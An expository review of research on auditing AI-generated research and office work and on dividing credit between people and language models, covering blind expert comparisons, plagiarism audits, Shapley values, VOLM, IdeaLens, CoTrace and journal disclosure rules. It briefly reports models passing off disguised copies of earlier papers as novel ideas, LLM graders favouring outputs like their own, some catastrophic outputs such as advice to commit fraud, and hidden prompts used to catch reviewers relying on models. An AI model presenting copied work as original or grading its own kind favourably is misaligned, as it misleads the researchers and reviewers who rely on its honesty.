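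The evidence that human ideas were better in the end is weaker. If we treat all 181 reviews as independent, the human ideas score significantly higher on most measures. But four or five reviewers read each paper, and a badly executed project will get low scores from all of them. When we average the scores for each project, none of the final differences is significant. The audit therefore shows that the model's ideas lost their lead, but it doesn't establish that they ended up worse than the human ideas.

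Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that a proposal would deserve publication if the experiments showed significant improvements. Reviewers of the finished papers could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that hardly anyone had mentioned at the proposal stage.

Some proposals also promised more than anyone could deliver in three months. Six of the model's 24 ideas included studies with human judges, which the researchers replaced with automatic grading to save time and money. One reviewer was excited about a plan to consult native speakers of several languages, and a later reviewer criticised the paper because nobody had consulted them. Scores for the model's ideas still fell more than scores for the human ideas when Si and colleagues left out these six.

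The original ratings predicted the final ones poorly for both kinds of idea. Among the model's ideas, those that reviewers first found more exciting tended to get lower final ratings for excitement. All of the ideas concerned ways of writing instructions for language models, and newer models may propose better ideas. But the first ratings were weak because of the limits on what reviewers could judge from a proposal, and a newer model doesn't remove those limits.

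### Looking for copied ideas

An idea can also seem novel because the reviewer doesn't know the paper it came from. Gupta and Pruthi (*All That Glitters is Not Novel*, 2025) asked 13 experts to assume that a model's research had been copied and to search for the source. The experts examined 50 documents: 36 new proposals generated with the software from the 2024 experiment, four proposals that experiment's researchers had published as examples, and ten papers by a system called The AI Scientist.

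The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a method that matched one or two earlier papers step by step). Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism and asked the earlier papers' authors to check those cases. The authors confirmed plagiarism in 12 of the 50 documents, or 24 percent. Including the cases where Gupta and Pruthi could not reach any author raises the figure to 36 percent.

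One of the confirmed copies was among the four published examples. It proposed building a "resonance graph" to estimate how uncertain a model is. An earlier paper had described the same method but called the graph a "weighted adjacency matrix". Experts in the 2024 experiment hadn't noticed the resemblance, probably because they had been told to rate novelty and feasibility but not to look for a source. Audit findings depend heavily on what the organiser asks the auditors to look for.

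Experts who expect plagiarism may also see too much of it. In four cases, researchers who wrote the earlier papers lowered a score by two points or more. Those researchers may have been quick to see their own work in someone else's, though anyone can check the published comparisons. The larger problem is that the experts examined no human proposals. Human researchers also reuse methods without knowing it or without saying so, and nobody measured how often equally suspicious experts would catch them. The audit shows that much of the model's apparent novelty was false, but not that models copy more than people do.

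Software was little help in finding the sources. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise the methods of 480 published papers and tested several ways to detect the copies. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised about 89 percent of the copies when they were shown the original alongside. When they had to search for the original, GPT-4o caught 69 percent and Claude 51 percent. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 it was given. LLM judges seem to have a related weakness. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research in which models' reviews of papers focused too much on technical validity and paid less attention to novelty than experts' reviews did.

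### A blind comparison of office work

Most people who use a model at work want something more ordinary than a research paper. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a large audit of such work, done for OpenAI. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing, law and engineering, along with their own finished work. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared a model's work with the professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

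The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6 percent of comparisons. It did especially well on appearance, such as page formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy, such as following instructions and calculating correctly. GPT-5 also did better than Claude when the task called for plain text. Layout is part of the job when a client asks for slides, so graders could reasonably reward it. But the overall win rate combines accuracy and presentation, and someone who needs correct figures could choose the wrong model by relying on it.

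In another test, GPT-5 lost to the professionals mainly because of formatting errors. More than half of its PDF files contained stray black squares. When Patwardhan and colleagues instructed it to check that its work was correct and to look at an image of each page, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by 5 points. Some of that gain may come from better content, since the instructions covered correctness as well as formatting.

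The graders may sometimes have recognised the models. OpenAI's models used many dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the names of models from the files but deliberately left the style and content alone. Rewriting everything in a plain style would have hidden the models better but also removed the presentation that graders were supposed to judge.

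A win rate also treats all losses alike. When other experts looked at a sample of GPT-5's losses, they most often called its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They rated about 29 percent of the losses as bad or worse, including roughly 3 percent that they rated as catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. They thought the model's work was better in 23 percent of the losses, which again shows how much experts disagree.

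The time that graders needed also gives a rough idea of what a model could save. Patwardhan and colleagues imagined a professional who tries the model once, reviews the result and does the whole task herself if it isn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × time by hand

Professionals took 404 minutes on average to do a task by hand. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, and reviewing its output took 109. GPT-5's win rate was 39 percent, so the expected time with the model is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. GPT-5 produced the work 90 times as fast as a professional, but a professional who used it this way would finish only 1.12 times as fast as without it. A professional who used GPT-4o, which had a win rate of 12.5 percent, would take longer than without a model.

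The real saving could be larger, because she could fix a weak draft instead of starting again, or accept one that was merely good enough. It could also be smaller, because the calculation leaves out the damage from a serious mistake that she misses. Nobody in the audit did a task with a model's help. The audit compared the model working alone with the professional working alone, on tasks with unusually complete instructions. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers gave it shorter instructions and left it to work out the context.

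Models have improved a great deal since these results, but comparable newer figures are hard to find. *LLM Benchmark Watch* lists 84.9 percent for GPT-5.5, but this figure needs confirmation because the source is secondary and has at least one doubtful release date. Artificial Analysis (2026) runs its own adaptation of the tasks, on which GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual rating scale, Astra would therefore win about 44 percent of comparisons between them. Astra also took far fewer steps per task (24 against 45), which may partly explain its lower score. Results from the adaptation aren't interchangeable with those from OpenAI's expert graders.

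### Disagreement, fatigue and bias

In OpenAI's audit, two experts grading the same piece of work agreed 71 percent of the time, with a tie counting as half agreement. If we ignore ties and assume that each side wins half the time, chance agreement would be 50 percent, so 71 percent corresponds to a kappa of about 0.4. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the experts 66 percent of the time, which seems close to human performance mainly because the experts agreed so little with each other. It agreed with them less on work by OpenAI's own stronger models, perhaps because models tend to favour answers like their own.

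Random disagreement makes a single verdict unreliable, but it largely cancels out over many verdicts. Each model in that audit had nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, so its average was fairly stable, but the two research papers had only one set of scores each. If a project has only a few auditors, it makes sense to ask them for specific faults that others can verify, as well as a grade.

Fatigue is harder to rule out. METR's maintainers reviewed several patches for the same problem, one per round, and METR found no sign that the maintainers became stricter or more lenient in later rounds. But the estimate was imprecise, and the chance of acceptance could have fallen by about 6 percentage points per round or risen by about 9. The check also covered only repeated reviews of the same problem, not tiredness at the end of a long day. An organiser can randomise the order for each auditor, plant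 errors both early and late, and see whether auditors catch fewer of the late ones.

Adding auditors won't remove a bias they all share. If every expert is impressed by good formatting, or distrusts anything that seems to come from a machine, the average grade will have the same bias. Presentation can also lower grades, as the dense prose of the two research papers did.

The organiser can measure bias against AI directly by giving the same report to two groups of auditors and telling one group that a person wrote it and the other that a model did. Any reliable difference in grades then comes from the label. If the report contains planted errors, the organiser can also see whether auditors who think a model wrote it search harder and catch more of them, or merely give lower marks.

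## Can credit be divided between a person and a model?

Experts who audit a report can judge how good it is, but they can rarely tell from the finished pages how much of the credit belongs to the analyst and how much to the model. People often want the answer as a percentage, which works when contributions add up, as when two people pick apples into one basket. But when a person and a model work on the same thing, their contributions tend to overlap or depend on each other, and there may be no natural way to divide the credit.

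### Losses that add up to 130

Suppose a person would score 40 on a task alone, a model would score 30 alone, and together they score 100. Removing the person lowers the score by 70, and removing the model lowers it by 60. These losses don't work as shares of the credit, because they add up to 130 and there are only 100 points to divide. The solo scores don't work either, because they add up to only 70.

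In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a result into shares that add up exactly to the whole. To apply it, we imagine that the person and the model join the task one after the other, and we credit each with the points they add.

| Order | Person adds | Model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Person first | 40 | 100 − 40 = 60 |
| Model first | 100 − 30 = 70 | 30 |
| Average | 55 | 45 |

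These averages, 55 for the person and 45 for the model, are their Shapley values. They add up to 100 because each row does.

The rule also works for more than two parties if we average over every possible order. *SAVOIR* (2026) applies it to each utterance in a conversation. But each extra party doubles the number of combinations to score, so an exact calculation for 20 utterances would need more than a million scores.

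According to *Explaining the "Why"* (2026), averaging over orders is the only additive rule that meets four conditions. The credits must add up to the joint result. A party that never adds anything must get no credit. Two parties that would add the same amount in every situation must get the same credit. And if the result is the sum of two separate results, each party's credit must be the sum of its credits for those two.

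We can get the same answer from these conditions without imagining any arrivals. The 100 points consist of 40 that the person produces with or without the model, 30 that the model produces with or without the person, and 30 that appear only when they work together. The person gets all of the 40 because the model adds nothing to it, and the model gets its own 30 for the same reason. Neither can produce any of the last 30 alone, so each gets half. That makes 40 + 15 = 55 for the person and 30 + 15 = 45 for the model.

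The even split of the last 30 points is a convention about fairness, and no experiment can confirm it. In shared work, usually only one of the two orders happens, because the person starts by setting the task. *It Pays to Brag?* (2026) cites a 1992 paper by Faigle and Kern that adapted the rule to cases where some parties have to come before others. If we count only the order with the person first, she gets 40 points and the model gets 60. She gets 15 points less than under the even split because she started the work.

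The shares also depend on how we measure the result. The analyst scores 60 on the bus report alone, the model scores 72 alone, and together they score 66. Shapley's rule gives her (60 − 6) / 2 = 27 points and the model (72 + 6) / 2 = 39. She gets 41 percent of the credit, even though the model scored higher without her. If the council counts only points above a pass mark of 50, the same three reports are worth 10, 22 and 16, and she gets 2 of the 16 points, or 12.5 percent.

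A single share is most misleading when each party was indispensable. If the person and the model would each score 0 alone and 100 together, the rule gives them 50 each. It gives the same shares if each would score 50 alone and 100 together. An employer told that the model deserves half the credit might conclude that dropping it would halve the result. That is correct in the second case, but in the first she would lose everything. The three scores (the person alone, the model alone, and both together) are more useful than the share calculated from them.

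Those scores are rarely available. Most experiments have no group in which the model works alone, and ordinary documents usually have nothing to be compared with. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of each party's contribution in the document or in the conversation that produced it.

### Words and ideas

*Value Over Language Model* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) describes a reviewer who reads a scientific paper closely and finds four flaws. For example, one of the proofs fails when n = 2, and the paper doesn't mention a closely related result. She gives her list to a language model, which expands it into a full review. The model wrote most of the words, but she found the flaws, which is much of what a reviewer is for.

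The share of the text that each party wrote is a poor measure of what they contributed. A detector of AI-written text would probably flag this review, correctly identifying the wording as a model's, but that wouldn't show how much the model contributed. The model's note about the eleven-month total added none of the model's own words to the bus report, yet it kept the council from rejecting the report.

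The amount of editing has the same weakness. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, Do, Mirani and colleagues (2026) cite research on people who correct machine translations, in which small changes sometimes took a lot of judgement and large ones were sometimes mechanical. They studied 30 beginners writing audio descriptions, which narrate what happens in a video for blind viewers. Some edits, such as moving a description to another moment in the video, didn't change the wording, so the researchers measured contributions to timing, playback and voice as well as text.

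Other researchers have tried to detect where a text's ideas came from, regardless of who wrote the words. In *IdeaLens*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) started with a million web documents that Pangram, a commercial detector, had labelled as human or AI. They had language models outline each document's points in different words, then trained their own detector, also called IdeaLens, to predict Pangram's label from the outline. For comparison, they trained a second detector on the full text of the same documents, using the same labels.

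IdeaLens flagged 94.9 percent of documents as AI when models wrote them from only a topic, but 6.8 percent when models wrote them from a complete outline of a human document. The detector trained on full text flagged 86.5 percent of the documents written from outlines, and Pangram's newest version flagged 92.4 percent. So the outlines seem to have directed IdeaLens to the ideas, even though its training labels came from a detector of AI-written text.

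Rajendhran and colleagues also tested the opposite case, in which 17 computer scientists wrote 50 stories from outlines of AI-generated stories. IdeaLens flagged 68 percent of them (95 percent interval 54 to 79), while Pangram flagged 8 percent. The writers had generally added their own events or details to the stories IdeaLens missed, so leaving some of those stories unflagged may have been partly correct.

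IdeaLens would probably classify the reviewer's ideas as human. It flagged 8.2 percent of research abstracts that a model had written from a human abstract, while Pangram flagged 96.4 percent. But IdeaLens labels ideas only as human or AI, so it can't divide the credit when both supplied ideas. It also relies on typical features of AI ideas, such as details that could apply to anything and claims that go beyond the evidence, so it could flag ideas that came entirely from a person who thinks in generalities.

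### How much of the output came from the prompt?

In *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2026), Xie, Qi and colleagues define the person's share as

φ = I(x; y) / I(y)

where x is what the person typed and y is what the model produced. I(y) is −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability that the model would produce this output with no input at all. This quantity, the surprisal, is larger for less likely outputs. I(x; y) is the amount by which the surprisal falls once the model has the person's input:

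I(x; y) = I(y) − I(y | x)

Each bit of surprisal halves a text's probability. Suppose a paragraph has a surprisal of 400 bits with no input and 100 bits given the person's prompt. The prompt accounts for 300 of the 400 bits, so φ, the prompt's share, is 75 percent.

Sharma and colleagues object that no input is the wrong baseline, because even the laziest user has to state the task. They are promoting a rival method, but the objection follows from the formula. Suppose a lazy reviewer attaches the paper and asks for a review. The resulting review might have a surprisal of 1,000 bits with no input and 500 bits given the paper and the request, so her share of the credit is 50 percent. The careful reviewer also supplies her list of flaws, which might reduce the surprisal of her review from 1,000 bits to 400, so her share is 60 percent. Most of the credit each gets is for information in the paper,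 which neither of them wrote.

The formula also requires the prompt, which an editor who receives the review doesn't have. Xie and colleagues offer a lower bound that doesn't require it, on the assumption that any plausible prompt would give each token of the output a probability of at least τ:

φ ≥ 1 − log(1/τ) / s

Here s is the output's average surprisal per token with no input. If τ is 0.5, log(1/τ) is 1 bit, and output with an average surprisal of 3 bits per token gets a share of at least 67 percent. Replacing common words with rarer ones could raise the average to 4 bits and the bound to 75 percent without changing the ideas. The bound therefore has much the same weakness as a detector of AI-written text. Someone also has to choose τ by hand for each model.

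### What a model would have written anyway

Sharma and colleagues use a different baseline, which is what a model writes when it has only the task description. They took the idea from baseball, where one statistic rates players by how much better they are than a replacement whom any team could hire cheaply. To score a news article, they give a model the headline and proceed as follows:

1. The model writes its own article from the headline.
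2. It lists the facts in the real article and an equal number from its own. Each fact has fixed fields, such as subject, action, object, quantity and date, to remove as much of the original wording as possible.
3. It writes a new article from each list, about as long as the original.
4. The researchers measure how surprising each new article is to the model when it has only the headline. They repeat the listing and rewriting to get a range of scores for both.
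5. If the articles based on the real one are reliably more surprising, the researchers remove some facts from both lists and return to step 3.
6. They stop when they can no longer detect a difference.

The score, which they call VOLM, is the share of facts they had to remove:

VOLM = 1 − share of facts that remain

The model never scores the author's own sentences, only articles that it has rewritten itself, so the author's style should have little effect.

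One of the articles reported that Venezuela had detained six military and police officials. The procedure removed seven of its ten facts before stopping, which gave a score of 0.7. The three remaining facts were that the authorities had arrested six members of the military and police, that President Maduro denied holding political prisoners, and that he accused the opposition of stirring up violence. A model could guess most of this from the headline. The removed facts included the names of people under arrest and where the police had found them, which a reporter had to find out.

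The median score was 0.7 for 100 human news articles and 0 for articles the model wrote from the same headlines. The scores clearly separate the two groups, but they are less reliable for single articles. The procedure normally removes whichever fact makes the article most surprising. In a version that takes less compute and removes facts from the end of the list, the article about Venezuela scored 1.0 instead of 0.7. Sharma and colleagues consider this version promising, but the two versions' rankings of the human articles agreed only weakly (a correlation of 0.27).

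The method still gave the human articles a group score of 1.0 after a model rewrote them from bullet points or translated them into German and back, and 0.9 after it did the same with Korean. Detectors of AI-written text usually fail this test. (The group scores come from average curves, so they aren't comparable with the median of 0.7.) But articles by a different model, Qwen, scored 0.5 as a group, and AI articles run through a paraphrasing tool scored 0.6. Neither set contained a person's ideas, so a perfect measure would have scored both close to zero.

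Some of that unearned score comes from style. As Sharma and colleagues made the lists of facts stricter, the difference between the model's own articles and the paraphrased ones shrank by 72 percent, while the difference between paraphrased and human articles hardly changed. The rest may come from real differences in content, because one model can include facts that another wouldn't.

They also tested 200 school essays and 200 peer reviews, with weaker results. When they first shortened the texts instead of listing facts, the reference model's own texts stood apart from every other group, as we would expect if the method was mostly detecting style. With strict lists of facts, Qwen's essays fell between the human essays and the reference model's, as its articles had. The essays scored lower than the news, which Sharma and colleagues attribute to students using fewer little-known facts. For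 peer reviews, they report results only from the shortened texts, so the evidence is weakest for the kind of writing that motivated the method.

In principle, VOLM handles the careful reviewer better than φ does. The task description for a review includes the whole paper, so she gets no credit for what the paper already contains. She scores well if the reference model, given the same paper, doesn't raise her points. But a stronger model might have noticed the failed proof, and then her score would fall even though she found the flaw herself, because VOLM estimates whether a model could have supplied the content, not whether one did.

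The choice of reference model therefore matters as much as the choice of baseline in an experiment. Sharma and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Points that are hard for it to predict might be easy for a current model, and a model with web search might have found the names of the Venezuelan officials. Anyone who reports a score should name the reference model and say what it could look up.

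### Tracing decisions through a conversation

If a record of the conversation exists, researchers can look up who proposed what. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoTrace, a program that uses language models to do this. CoTrace first identifies what the conversation was meant to produce, such as a plan for a day in Manhattan. It then breaks this goal into yes-or-no requirements, such as whether the plan includes a rest stop after lunch.

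CoTrace also divides each message into small actions and labels each action as shaping the goal, carrying it out (execution), or neither. For every requirement, a language model judges which actions influenced it, directly or indirectly, and scores the influence from 1 to 5. Adding up the scores gives each party's share of shaping and of execution.

Suppose the model suggests that the fall in bus passengers might vary by time of day, and the analyst then asks for a breakdown by hour. Her request creates the requirement, so it scores 5. The model's suggestion prompted the request and might score 3. She then gets 5/8 of the credit for shaping this requirement, and the model gets 3/8. If we counted only who asked for the breakdown, she would get all of it.

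Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 conversations that people had shared from commercial chatbots, covering programming, data analysis, writing and planning. Depending on the task, the models accounted for 11 to 26 percent of the shaping and 96 to 99 percent of the execution.

The figure for shaping is low partly because of the level of detail at which it was measured. Models rarely set the overall aim, but they contributed far more to individual requirements, at 33 percent in writing, 38 percent in planning and 47 percent in data analysis. Users also often discovered what they wanted by looking at what the model had made. In a sample of 30 requirements that users introduced under a model's influence, 18 came after the model supplied something to react to, such as a draft or a plan.

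The high figure for execution is less informative than it looks, because in a chatbot conversation the model produces nearly everything the user asks for. If the user then spends two hours rewriting the draft in a word processor, none of that work appears in the record.

A user can raise a model's share of the shaping by giving vaguer instructions, without the model contributing more to the quality of the result. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, one model played the user and another the assistant. When the simulated user was prompted to be vague, the assistant's share of the requirements rose from 31 to 70 percent. But the number of requirements in a session had essentially no correlation with the quality of the output (−0.002).

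### How far to trust the trace

One member of the team checked a sample of CoTrace's output and judged 96.6 percent of the goals, 92.2 percent of the requirements and 95.1 percent of the influence labels correct. These figures cover only what CoTrace extracted, so they don't show how many requirements or influences it missed. Six of the nine errors in the influence labels credited the wrong party, which is the most serious kind of mistake for a tool that assigns credit.

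The results also depend on which language model acts as the judge. Kim and colleagues mainly used GPT-5.2. When they used Claude 4.5 Sonnet instead, its requirements overlapped with GPT-5.2's by 70 percent on average. With Llama 3.1 8B, the overlap was only 28 percent. Llama traced 77 percent of requirements to something the assistant had written, compared with 37 percent for GPT-5.2. Claude's judgments of which users had done more of the shaping matched GPT-5.2's fairly well (a correlation of 0.84), but only when both started from the same list of requirements.

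To find out how much such errors matter, Kim and colleagues randomly corrupted the judge's output. Even at a 30 percent error rate, the models' share of shaping changed by less than one percentage point and their share of execution by five points. But we can learn little from this test about a judge like Llama that consistently credits the assistant, because its errors wouldn't cancel out.

Ten people also used CoTrace to examine their own work. Each planned one trip with a language model and another with a human partner. They rated their own and the model's contributions to the trip they had planned with the model on a five-point scale, then looked at CoTrace's analysis and rated them again. Their rating of their own part in the execution fell by 1.8 points on average, and their rating of the model's part rose by 0.5. Nine said they had noticed something new about the collaboration. One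 was surprised by how many decisions the model had made without explicit instructions.

Participants' ratings of who had shaped the plan moved in different directions. Ratings of the model's part changed by an average of 1.6 points, up or down, but the mean rating fell by only 0.4. So CoTrace didn't simply persuade people that the model had done more than they thought.

Kim and colleagues interpret these changes as evidence that people misjudge their own AI-assisted work. They may be right, but the study shows only that people changed their answers, not that the new answers were more accurate. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have moved their answers towards the numbers on the screen. A comparison group shown false numbers would help test this, because people who were correcting real mistakes should resist false numbers.

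One participant thought CoTrace had missed her main contribution. She had used the model's output as a list of possibilities and chosen among them, and she said the tool "doesn't see the cognitive work of choosing between the items." A record of messages can include a choice but leaves out the thinking behind it, so someone who considers eight hotels for an hour may type the same sentence as someone who picks the first one.

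### A second reviewer

The careful reviewer found the flaws herself and had a model write the review. A second reviewer asks a model to find flaws in the paper, then writes the review in her own words. The table shows what each method would probably report about the two. Nobody has run this test, so the entries are predictions based on how the methods work.

| Method | Reviewer finds the flaws, model writes | Model finds the flaws, reviewer writes |
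|---|---|---|
| Detector of AI-written text | AI | Human |
| IdeaLens | Human | AI |
| Information share (φ) | A little above the share for a bare request | Doesn't apply, because the model didn't write the review |
| VOLM | High, if the reference model misses the flaws | Low, if the reference model finds them too |
| CoTrace | Reviewer shaped the task, model carried it out | Reviewer shaped the task, model carried it out |

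CoTrace could give the two reviewers similar shares because finding flaws on request counts as execution. An editor who read the full trace could tell the reviewers apart by where each flaw first appeared. But under CoTrace's instructions, the judge should not treat content as a requirement, so the careful reviewer's flaws may not count as shaping unless she explicitly tells the model to include them.

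The trace is also useless if the conversation is incomplete. The second reviewer could get her list of flaws from one chatbot and paste it into another, which would write the review. The record of the second conversation would look just like the careful reviewer's. If the reference model finds the same flaws, VOLM might expose her, but it would also be unfair to the careful reviewer. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating a score as proof of authorship, and Rajendhran and colleagues give a similar warning about their detector.

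All of these methods can also give credit for mistakes. Suppose the careful reviewer misreads a table and complains that a medical trial had 37 patients when it had 73. A model given the paper would be unlikely to make this claim, so the claim would probably raise her VOLM score. It would also raise φ, because it came from her prompt, and CoTrace would attribute it to her as readily as a true one. But if she and the reference model both noticed the paper's most serious flaw, pointing it out would add little to her VOLM score. Sharma and colleagues accept this, and explain that "value" in the name refers to how hard the content is for a model to produce, not to its merit.

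An editor who wants to know what of value the reviewer and the model each contributed could trace individual points in the review instead of dividing the credit into shares. An expert would mark which points are true and important, without knowing where they came from, and someone else would then trace those points through the notes and conversations. The result might be that the reviewer found the failed proof, while the model noticed the missing reference and wrote the text. This takes longer than running a detector and still relies on honest records, but someone can check each part of the result, and nobody has to weigh the missing reference against the failed proof.

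Even a complete trace wouldn't settle how much credit the reviewer deserves. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues that whether the model's help should reduce her professional credit depends on social and institutional rules. Kim and colleagues had two graduate students use CoTrace to assess how other students had used a language model in an assignment. The two graders found broadly similar patterns of use, but one lowered a student's mark to 0 while the other left the same student's mark at 100.

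## How is credit assigned in practice, and do claims of discovery hold up?

Colleagues assign credit for AI-assisted work by what seems fair, authors by what they remember, and journals by their own rules. Most of them don't use formulas or tracing tools. A company that announces a discovery by its model is also claiming credit for the model, and outsiders can often check at least part of that claim.

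### Less credit for the same contribution

He, Houde and Weisz (2025), in *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, asked 155 employees of a large technology company to imagine writing a document with a partner. A randomly chosen half imagined an AI system as the partner, and the rest imagined a colleague. Participants decided how to name the authors for each of 17 kinds of help. The researchers scored the answers from −3 (the participant is the sole author) to 3 (the partner is), with 0 for equal authorship.

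| What the partner does | Credit to an AI | Credit to a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 |
| Adds new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 |
| Writes about half of the text | −0.67 | −0.16 |
| Turns the participant's notes into a coherent text | −0.04 | 0.17 |
| Writes the full text when asked | 2.05 | 2.70 |
| Writes the full text without being asked | 2.48 | 2.04 |

The AI got reliably less credit for 11 of the 17. For correcting spelling, participants would typically thank a colleague in the acknowledgements but not mention an AI. The other six differences, including those for adding new ideas and for turning notes into a text, were small enough to be due to chance. When the partner wrote everything unasked, the AI got slightly more credit than the colleague, though this could also be due to chance.

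People can reasonably give an AI less credit than a colleague, because credit can also reward effort or a willingness to answer for the result, and a colleague offers both. But someone who judges a model's contribution from the acknowledgements will tend to underestimate it. The scenarios were also imaginary, and people may give more or less credit when their own name is on the document.

Participants gave more credit for changes to content than for changes to form, whoever the partner was. By that standard, a model that finds the flaws in a paper deserves more credit than one that writes up a reviewer's own list of flaws.

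In *Who Shaped What?*, Sahni, Dierk and colleagues (2026) studied credit for work that people had actually done. Twenty people edited images with an AI tool, sometimes choosing what to change and sometimes responding to its suggestions. Fourteen of them rated their own contribution lower when the AI had suggested what to edit. Participants then looked at a record of their session, which reminded them of steps they had forgotten but didn't always change whom they credited. Similar records could mean different things, because one person might have been pushing the AI towards an idea she already had while another was exploring an idea from the AI.

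### Whose idea was it?

Without a record, people have to rely on memory. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) tested how well 184 people remembered what they had done with a chatbot. Each participant came up with 40 short ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, then wrote a sentence about each one. They used a chatbot for half the ideas and half the sentences. About a week later, they saw their sentences again, mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each one they remembered working on, they said whether the idea and the sentence had come from them alone or from working with AI.

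| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence | Confidence about the idea (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85.2 |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% | 80.0 |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80.3 |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% | 78.9 |

When people had put the chatbot's idea into their own words, they claimed about 62 percent of these ideas as their own, a higher error rate than the 50 percent expected from random guessing. They also made the opposite mistake, crediting the AI with 36 percent of their own ideas when it had written the sentence. They seem to have inferred who had the idea from who wrote the sentence, which is a reasonable guess if you can't remember but is wrong whenever the two differ.

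Their confidence barely reflected these errors. They were only about 5 points less confident about AI ideas they had put in their own words than about work they had done entirely alone. Among their answers about the reworded AI ideas, the more confident ones were slightly less likely to be right.

The test may exaggerate the problem. People saw only the finished sentences, not the original ideas, which encouraged them to guess from the wording. They had also produced 40 ideas in one session, and someone who spends a month on a single report might remember better where its main argument came from.

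Still, the results suggest that someone can take credit for a model's idea without being dishonest. If the analyst rewrites a model's explanation for the fall in bus passengers, she may remember it as her own by the time the council asks where it came from. The safest time to note the source is while she is working.

### Credit and blame

*Generative AI Entails a Credit-Blame Asymmetry* (2023) argues that using a model makes credit harder to earn but doesn't reduce blame. To earn credit for something good, people usually have to show effort or talent, or make some sacrifice, and a model lets them produce good text without much of these. But we can blame them as much as before for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they never intended it.

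Suppose the analyst pastes in the model's paragraph about a national trend without checking it, and the paragraph is false. She deserves blame for misleading the council, though she would have deserved little credit had it been true. The argument is weaker if she spends a day checking the paragraph against national statistics, because she can then earn credit for the checking.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, tested how people in four countries assign credit and blame to users of a standard language model, users of a personalised one and people who used no AI. Participants generally gave users of the personalised model more credit for beneficial output than they gave users of the standard one. For harmful output, the type of model made no reliable difference to blame, with a partial exception among Chinese participants.

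How the text was made seems to affect credit more than blame, as the argument predicts. But participants in the United Kingdom blamed people more for using either model than for using no model, which goes beyond what the argument predicts. They may regard using a model as careless in itself.

Credit can also be based on something other than effort. In *What Makes Creation Human?*, Cao (2026) argues that authorship depends on whether a person's reasons shaped the work as it developed. Having the first idea, making the final selection, or performing many of the steps isn't enough. The person's reasons can change along the way, but she has to reflect on them, they have to affect what happens next, and she must be able to reject the direction the system is taking.

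On this view, an analyst who rejects three of the model's explanations because they don't fit the weekday figures has a better claim to authorship than one who types fifty prompts and keeps the last answer. Cao offers the conditions partly as questions for creators to ask themselves, but an editor would have to trust their answers.

### Who will defend the judgement?

Even a complete record of contributions would not settle who should answer for a mistake. *When No One Owns the Judgment* uses peer review to explain why. One reviewer may take an objection from a model, check it against the manuscript and agree with it. Another may submit the same objection without understanding it. The record would show that the objection came from a model in both cases, but only the first reviewer could defend it if the manuscript's authors disputed it.

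The AI conference ICML had two policies for reviewers in 2026. One banned the use of language models in reviewing, while the other let reviewers use them to understand the paper and polish the language but limited how much of the assessment they could delegate. The organisers used hidden prompts to look for violations of the ban, and rejected hundreds of submissions over reviews that appeared to break it. This check could detect model use, but not whether the reviewer had formed the opinions in the review.

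*When No One Owns the Judgment* proposes that institutions choose a few judgements for which a named person must be able to explain the reasoning and correct any errors. For a review, these could include how novel the paper is and whether to accept it. This would need much less record-keeping than a full trace. However, a reviewer could still claim a judgement she never made, and an editor would sometimes have to ask her a follow-up question to find out.

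### What journals require

Journals have mostly agreed that a model cannot be an author. In January 2026, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) added a section on AI to its recommendations. According to Journal Metrics, the section bars listing AI tools as authors and requires researchers to disclose their use of AI when they submit a paper. Enago's *ICMJE 2026 Revised Recommendations* explains that an AI system cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. The journal *Nature* had already adopted similar reasoning.

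Under the ban, a model could supply a paper's main idea and write every sentence without being listed as an author, so readers have to learn how much it contributed from disclosures. Many disclosure rules require very little detail. He, Houde and Weisz give the example of Draft One, software that helps police officers write reports and requires them to tick a box to disclose that they used AI. The tick doesn't show whether the software corrected a comma or wrote the whole account of an arrest.

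Few researchers disclose using AI. *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) describes two research letters on papers submitted to medical journals, in which between 3.3 and 5.7 percent of authors reported using it. For journals in the JAMA Network, the most common reported use was correcting or refining language (68 percent). The true rates are probably higher, but the letters can't show by how much.

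Some authors may not disclose their AI use because they think it was too minor to mention or have forgotten it. Others probably fear losing credit. *When No One Owns the Judgment* cites interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where many journalists used AI for drafting, translation and editing but were reluctant to tell colleagues for fear of seeming lazy. If authors lose credit only when they disclose, a disclosure rule gives them a reason to stay silent. Journals could reduce this incentive by stating which uses are acceptable and don't affect credit.

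### Who found it, and who checked it?

In *From Formulation to Articulation*, a proposal from information theory (the mathematics of communication and data compression), Tian and Narayanan (2026) recommend that papers state in more detail what AI did at each of four stages: choosing the problem, solving it, verifying the solution and explaining it. They reject percentage splits because measuring by time spent, amount of text or importance to the result would give different numbers.

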